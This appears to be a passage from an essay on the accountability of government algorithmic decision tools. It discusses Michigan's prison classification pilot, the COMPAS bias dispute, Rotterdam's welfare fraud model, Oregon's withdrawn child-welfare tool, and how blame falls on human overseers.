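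Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then review this justification before the agency could use the tool.

People sometimes catch errors, as workers in Allegheny County did using information from the call and the family's records. This limits Green's first claim but fits his proposal, since it suggests that an agency should find out whether its own staff have such independent information.

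Oversight has purposes other than accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may be included in a decision to treat people with dignity, give reasons, slow the process down or take responsibility. At his parole hearing in Louisiana, for instance, Alonzo Allen had a chance to respond to his risk score. But these purposes do not justify a bad tool, because an agency can have someone listen to prisoners without using a risk score.

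Whatever replaces imperfect oversight could be worse. Louisiana took away the board's discretion but kept the score, which left prisoners like Calvin Alexander worse off. Green proposes scrutinising the tool as well as the reviewer, which would avoid this outcome, but a legislator could cite only his criticism of human oversight to justify full automation.

His objection also applies to the FDA's test, which exempts software from regulation partly because a professional can check it. The exemption would be easier to defend if developers always had to show that professionals notice wrong recommendations.

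### Michigan's prison classification pilot

On 1 December 2026, the Michigan Department of Corrections began testing a new tool for assigning prisoners to security levels at selected men's prisons. The department's announcement, reproduced in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, says the pilot will test how well the tool performs before the department considers wider use. The state holds about 32,000 people at four general levels. A prisoner's level affects how freely he can move around, how closely staff supervise him and whether he can take some vocational or college courses.

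The department worked with Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation. According to the developer's account in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (Knutsson, 2026), the tool follows rules and does not use AI to classify prisoners. This may affect which laws apply, but a rules-based tool can still use a wrong record or overlook something important, so it needs review as much as any other.

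The department expects to predict future violence about 30 percent more accurately. Daily Press describes the goal as reducing the risk of violence by 30 percent, which is a different claim, because better predictions prevent violence only if staff use them well. The accuracy claim is also unclear. It could mean that the new system identifies more of the prisoners who later become violent, for example 52 of every 100 instead of 40, or that it makes 30 percent fewer mistakes of all kinds. Neither figure measures how many peaceful prisoners end up at a higher level than they need.

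*Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) notes that the announcement does not explain how the department calculated the figure, what information the tool uses, whether staff can override it or how the department will look for bias. Existing rules partly cover review. Under the Michigan Administrative Code's *Security classification*, as it stood in September 2024, a committee appointed by the warden decides most security levels. Prisoners must be placed at the least restrictive level consistent with safety and their other needs, "after examination of all relevant information", and can file a grievance against a reclassification.

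If that rule still applies, the committee has authority and a standard to apply. It could not lawfully adopt the tool's level without considering, for example, a recent report that a prisoner had left a gang. *Prisoner Placement and Transfer* (2017), an older Michigan Department of Corrections policy, also required a senior official to approve most transfers between prisons, while wardens could approve moves between levels within their own prison. A second approval helps only if the second official sees more than a form stating the new level.

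Lack of time may be the greater problem. The new system will use real-time data for continuing reviews, whereas the old one collected information on a schedule. This could help prisoners whose behaviour has improved, who would otherwise wait months for a lower level. But if the committees have to handle twice as many reviews with the same staff, they will have half as long for each.

An audit of five Michigan prisons and a camp programme, summarised by NCJRS (1987), found that 29 of 69 departures from the normal security classification lacked documented approval from the right person, as did 46 of 110 waivers. It also found 3,126 prisoners at security levels that did not match the department's policies, largely because the prisons were short of beds. The audit is nearly 40 years old, but a bed shortage could still lead staff to override a tool for a reason unrelated to the prisoner, and reviewers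 would need to see that reason in the file.

Software can make such records easier to keep. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification*, a page about its general product, describes a system that tracks every override, lets staff record their reasons and shows managers where overrides cluster. If Michigan has these functions, they could reveal a rule that staff often find wrong, but not cases in which the tool was wrong and everyone followed it. To look for those cases, the department could ask a second committee to classify a random sample of prisoners without seeing the tool's level, then publish how often the committee's level was higher or lower than the tool's.

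## Holding an agency to account

A prison service that publishes how often its reviewers disagree with a tool gives the public useful information, but it may not have to answer to anyone for the result. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

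On this definition, openness alone is not accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine what an agency publishes. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their recommendations, so they depend on a parliament to press the minister, who can then press the agency.

An explanation of an output meets only part of the first condition. Suppose a committee of elected councillors asks the invented agency why it sent a social worker to the mother's home so urgently. The agency replies that four earlier referrals raised the predicted chance of removal to 35 percent. This explains the score, but the committee also needs to know why the agency bought the tool, why it set the threshold at 30 percent and why nobody noticed that two of the referrals belonged to the neighbours.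 Even with full answers, the committee can hold the agency to account only if it can question them and act on them, for example by refusing to renew the tool's funding.

### A gap that no single explanation can show

Suppose courts use a tool that rates defendants "high" or "low". In two groups of 1,000 people, 60 percent of those rated high reoffend, as do 20 percent of those rated low. The rating therefore means the same thing in both groups. But half of group A reoffends, compared with 30 percent of group B. If h is the share of a group rated high and b is the share that reoffends, then:

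0.6 × h + 0.2 × (1 − h) = b, so h = (b − 0.2) / 0.4

This gives 75 percent for group A and 25 percent for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 750 | 250 |
| Rated high but did not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Rated low but reoffended | 50 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 60% (300 of 500) | 14% (100 of 700) |
| Missed, among those who did reoffend | 10% (50 of 500) | 50% (150 of 300) |

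Someone in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is about four times as likely to get a high rating as a similar person in group B. Even if all 2,000 people received a perfectly accurate explanation, such as "three earlier arrests and an age of 19 raised your rating", none of them could discover this gap from it. Somebody would need to know everyone's rating, what they did afterwards and which group they belonged to.

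If the developers removed the gap by changing the tool so that group A had the same two error rates as group B, 78 percent of the people rated high in group A would reoffend, compared with 60 percent in group B. A judge would then have to interpret a "high" rating differently for each group. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool's ratings can have the same meaning and the same error rates in both groups only if the tool never makes mistakes.

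### The COMPAS dispute

This problem was central to the dispute about whether COMPAS is racially biased. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two people arrested in Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 when he stole tools from a shop. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, but his score was 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

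Two cases cannot establish a pattern, so the reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for people whom the reporters could follow for two years, counting a medium or high score as a flag:

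| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and colleagues concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued for *predictive parity*, the kind of comparison in the last row, which tests whether a flag means much the same thing for both groups.

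Both sides could cite correct figures. In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, and a difference like that produces unequal error rates even if flagged defendants reoffend at the same rate in both groups. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that a mistake in how the reporters assembled the data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 percent. Correcting it changes the last row of the table but has little effect on the first two.

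Which comparison should count depends on what the score is for, so more statistics would not settle the question. If a court detains people with high scores, the first row matters a great deal, because it describes people who are detained but would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who wants to know how seriously to take a score of 8 needs figures like those in the last row. A legislature that authorises such a tool should see both sets of figures and say which errors it is prepared to accept.

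Neither comparison removes the problem with using arrests as the predicted outcome. The reporters counted a new arrest as reoffending, so any bias in policing affects all three rows.

### Whether a tool helps

A list of reasons can show that four referrals raised the predicted chance of removal, but not whether removal is a good measure of danger to a child. To check that, the researchers in Larimer County had to compare scores with hospital records. Estimating whether the tool made children safer required a randomised trial.

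Larger studies without randomisation have mixed results. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) compared more than a million investigations in 121 counties before and after agencies adopted risk tools. These tools informed investigations already under way, not decisions about whether to start one. Confirmed findings of maltreatment fell by about 1 percent overall. They fell among Black and Hispanic children but rose among high-risk children, many of whom came from families on public assistance. The tools did not reduce later findings of maltreatment, although preventing further harm was one of their purposes. The effects also varied between counties, so an agency cannot assume that a tool will work as it did elsewhere.

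Allegheny County's results look better. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied reports made there between 2010 and 2020. The tool narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children by about three percentage points and roughly halved the gap in removals within three months. Earlier research on the county found a smaller change in the investigation gap, or none.

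Rittenhouse and colleagues also found fewer unnecessary investigations and fewer missed cases for both groups, but they judged this by later removals, which depend partly on the agency's own decisions. Vaithianathan also helped build the Colorado tools. The result may still be right, but a county that relies on it should want researchers with no stake in such tools to repeat the analysis.

A tool can also be unacceptable however well it predicts. The Netherlands used a system called SyRI to look for possible welfare fraud in whole neighbourhoods. A court in The Hague outlawed it for violating Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*). Accurately explaining why SyRI had picked out a particular address would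 not have answered that objection.

### Five hazards in Rotterdam

Buszydlik and colleagues at Delft University of Technology mention several Dutch scandals over welfare algorithms but examine one system in depth. Dutch cities must periodically re-examine people on long-term benefits. Rotterdam used a model with 315 features to help choose whom to re-examine, and in 2019 the model's selections led to 22 percent of the city's fraud investigations. The city stopped using it in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, later obtained the code and training data and found that the model selected people from vulnerable groups more often than expected.

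The researchers used a method from system safety, a field of engineering that treats accidents as failures to control a whole system. They mapped who in the city could influence a re-examination, from the consultants who recorded information about clients to the politicians who helped set the number of cases. They then looked for controls that someone might fail to apply, apply at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time, or that were unsafe in themselves. This produced five hazards. For each one, they assumed that the city had the best explanations imaginable and considered whether these would help:

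| Hazard | Would explanations help? |
|---|---|
| Biased data and unsuitable features | Not enough. They may prompt managers to think about the features, but experts must judge which ones are acceptable |
| Staff cannot interpret or correct the model's selections | Partly. They may point staff to cases or groups that need attention |
| People do not know that a model selected them | No. The city has to tell them |
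| People find it hard to complain | Partly. They may learn what would lower their score, such as keeping appointments |
| The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have cleared | No. The city has to change how it makes selections |

Explanations could therefore reasonably be expected to reduce only two of the five hazards, and only in part. The model's 315 features form 49,455 possible pairs, so staff could check only a small fraction of the ways two features might combine to disadvantage a group. Some of the counterfactual explanations the researchers generated for the model changed as many as 70 features, too many to be of much use to a benefit claimant. A simpler type of model with the same 315 features would not have been much easier to follow.

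"Two out of five" is not a general success rate for explanations. Other analysts might have divided the hazards differently, and the researchers relied on public documents because the city declined an interview. But the reasoning behind the table does not depend on the exact count. For example, an explanation will do little for someone whom investigators have already cleared twice if the city keeps selecting them. For *Elucidating a 'black-box' transcends explaining the algorithm*, Rajiv (2023) interviewed 16 managers, data scientists and other staff at two Dutch national agencies, and also concluded that some of their problems with AI could not be solved by explaining the algorithm alone.

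Rotterdam also had trouble with the first element of Bovens's definition, an actor who has to answer. The city's audit office reported in 2021 that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole system, partly because two departments had worked on it. Staff had written software to test whether the model treated groups unequally, but the people who operated the model never used that software.

### Other ways to examine a tool

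Each of the main alternatives gives different people something to act on:

| Instrument | What people can learn from it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Validation study | How often the tool errs, and for which groups | The agency, or a court deciding how much weight to give a score |
| Independent audit | How staff use the tool and who is responsible for it | The elected body that receives the report |
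| Public register | That the tool exists and what it is for | Journalists, lawyers and people who suspect that it affected them |
| Impact assessment | What harm the agency expects, before it starts | The officials who approve the tool |
| Trial | Whether people are better off | The agency and its funders |

The value of a validation study depends on who does it. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 American tools for predicting reoffending, which found that most had been validated in only one or two US studies, often by their own developers. Developers can do honest work, but a court or council should ask for the data so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

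Public registers solve a more basic problem by letting people find out which tools exist, which they need to know before they can question them. By the end of 2024, the Dutch register listed 674 algorithms. Buszydlik and colleagues counted 80 that dealt with social welfare, 28 of them for detecting fraud. The UK's official record of the barring service's summary tool lists risks but gives no accuracy figure, so a member of parliament could use it to prepare questions but could not tell from it how well the tool worked.

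Impact assessments are forecasts, and an agency may never check whether they came true. Checking can also be hard. In 2018 Oregon introduced a tool, inspired by Allegheny County's, that scored reports of child abuse and neglect. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety Along the Life of a Case* (2019) lists the results the department expected by the end of that year, but warns that the effect of any one change might be difficult to identify, because the department had centralised its hotline, changed its screening practice and brought in many new staff at about the same time. If the department had introduced the tool in randomly chosen teams first, it could have compared them with the others.

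### Oregon withdraws its tool

Oregon's developers had tried to prevent racial bias by using only the child welfare agency's own data and adding what the state called a "fairness correction". But in May 2022 the department told staff by email that hotline workers would stop using the tool at the end of June. It said the decision followed "extensive analysis" and was meant to reduce disparities in who was investigated. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that a spokesman would not explain the decision further or describe any disparities behind it. He said the tool was no longer necessary because the state's new screening process could not use it.

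The announcement came a few weeks after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny County's tool. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had then asked the department about racial bias. The department said it had long been considering a change, so his questions may have had little to do with its decision.

On Bovens's definition this was weak accountability, even though withdrawal is the most drastic thing an agency can do to a tool. The senator and the reporters could ask questions, but the department did not publicly justify its conduct. Families it had investigated because of a high score could not learn whether the score had been unfair, and other states could not learn whether the fairness correction had failed or the tool had stopped fitting the state's procedures. The department could have published its analysis without naming any family.

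It also replaced the tool with another structured method, which many American agencies use, and said the new process would lead to better and fairer decisions. To judge that claim, a forum would need the same figures for both methods, including how many children in danger each missed.

### Who gets the blame

When a decision goes badly wrong, people may blame whoever was closest to it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies an existing idea, the "moral crumple zone", to AI. The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a large system fails. After the Chernobyl disaster, for example, much of the blame fell on the plant's operators. The paper argues that keeping a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users in the same way, while AI suppliers disclaim responsibility for harm.

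Explanations could make this worse. Suppose the screen lists four earlier referrals, but the screener closes the report and the child is later injured. An inquiry could say that the screener ignored a clear warning or, if the screener had followed a score that was wrong, that the list should have revealed the mistake. In either case, the inquiry might pay less attention to the managers who allowed 12 minutes for each report or the developers who left the current allegation out of the model.

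Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) make a related argument in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, but mainly about other scapegoats. They think that software may itself seem blameworthy if it appears to give reasons, and that people who are told how to change a result may seem to control it even when they don't. For example, a welfare claimant told to keep more appointments might be blamed for a high fraud score. Both effects would draw attention away from the developers. Lima and colleagues mention front-line users only briefly, as people who may take on developers' responsibility.

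Experiments suggest that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other team member is an AI system than when it is a person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people to imagine that a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Participants rated the human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI system. The difference appeared even when participants imagined being the human member themselves. They seem to have assumed that the AI had less freedom to act differently.

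The result changes when people have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone, and software limited them to six, four, two or one possible actions in an emergency. Those with only one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others, whose sense of responsibility did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions. A screener who believes managers will not tolerate disagreement with a score may therefore feel little responsibility for following it, while outsiders still blame the screener. Neither experiment varied whether people received an explanation, so the claim that explanations shift blame to front-line staff is plausible but still needs a direct test.

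The best reply to the charge is that a forum without explanations can ask only vague questions. ProPublica's reporters could measure the gap in error rates but could not find out what caused it, because Northpointe kept its calculations secret. The company told them that the formula included education and whether a defendant had a job, but not how much weight each had. Researchers later described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. Northpointe, by then called equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these items measured people's needs and were not used in the risk score. A legislator who had the actual list of inputs and their weights would not have to settle that dispute and could ask why being unemployed should count towards keeping someone in jail.

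Lima and colleagues also consider explainable systems necessary, and they prefer interpretable models to post-hoc explanations. They want agencies to record the human decisions behind a tool from the time they commission it, which would help protect front-line staff. In the invented family's case, the record would name the people who chose removal as the predicted outcome, set the threshold and decided how many reports each worker should handle. An inquiry into the urgent visit could then question the manager who set the 30 percent threshold as well as the social worker who followed the rule.
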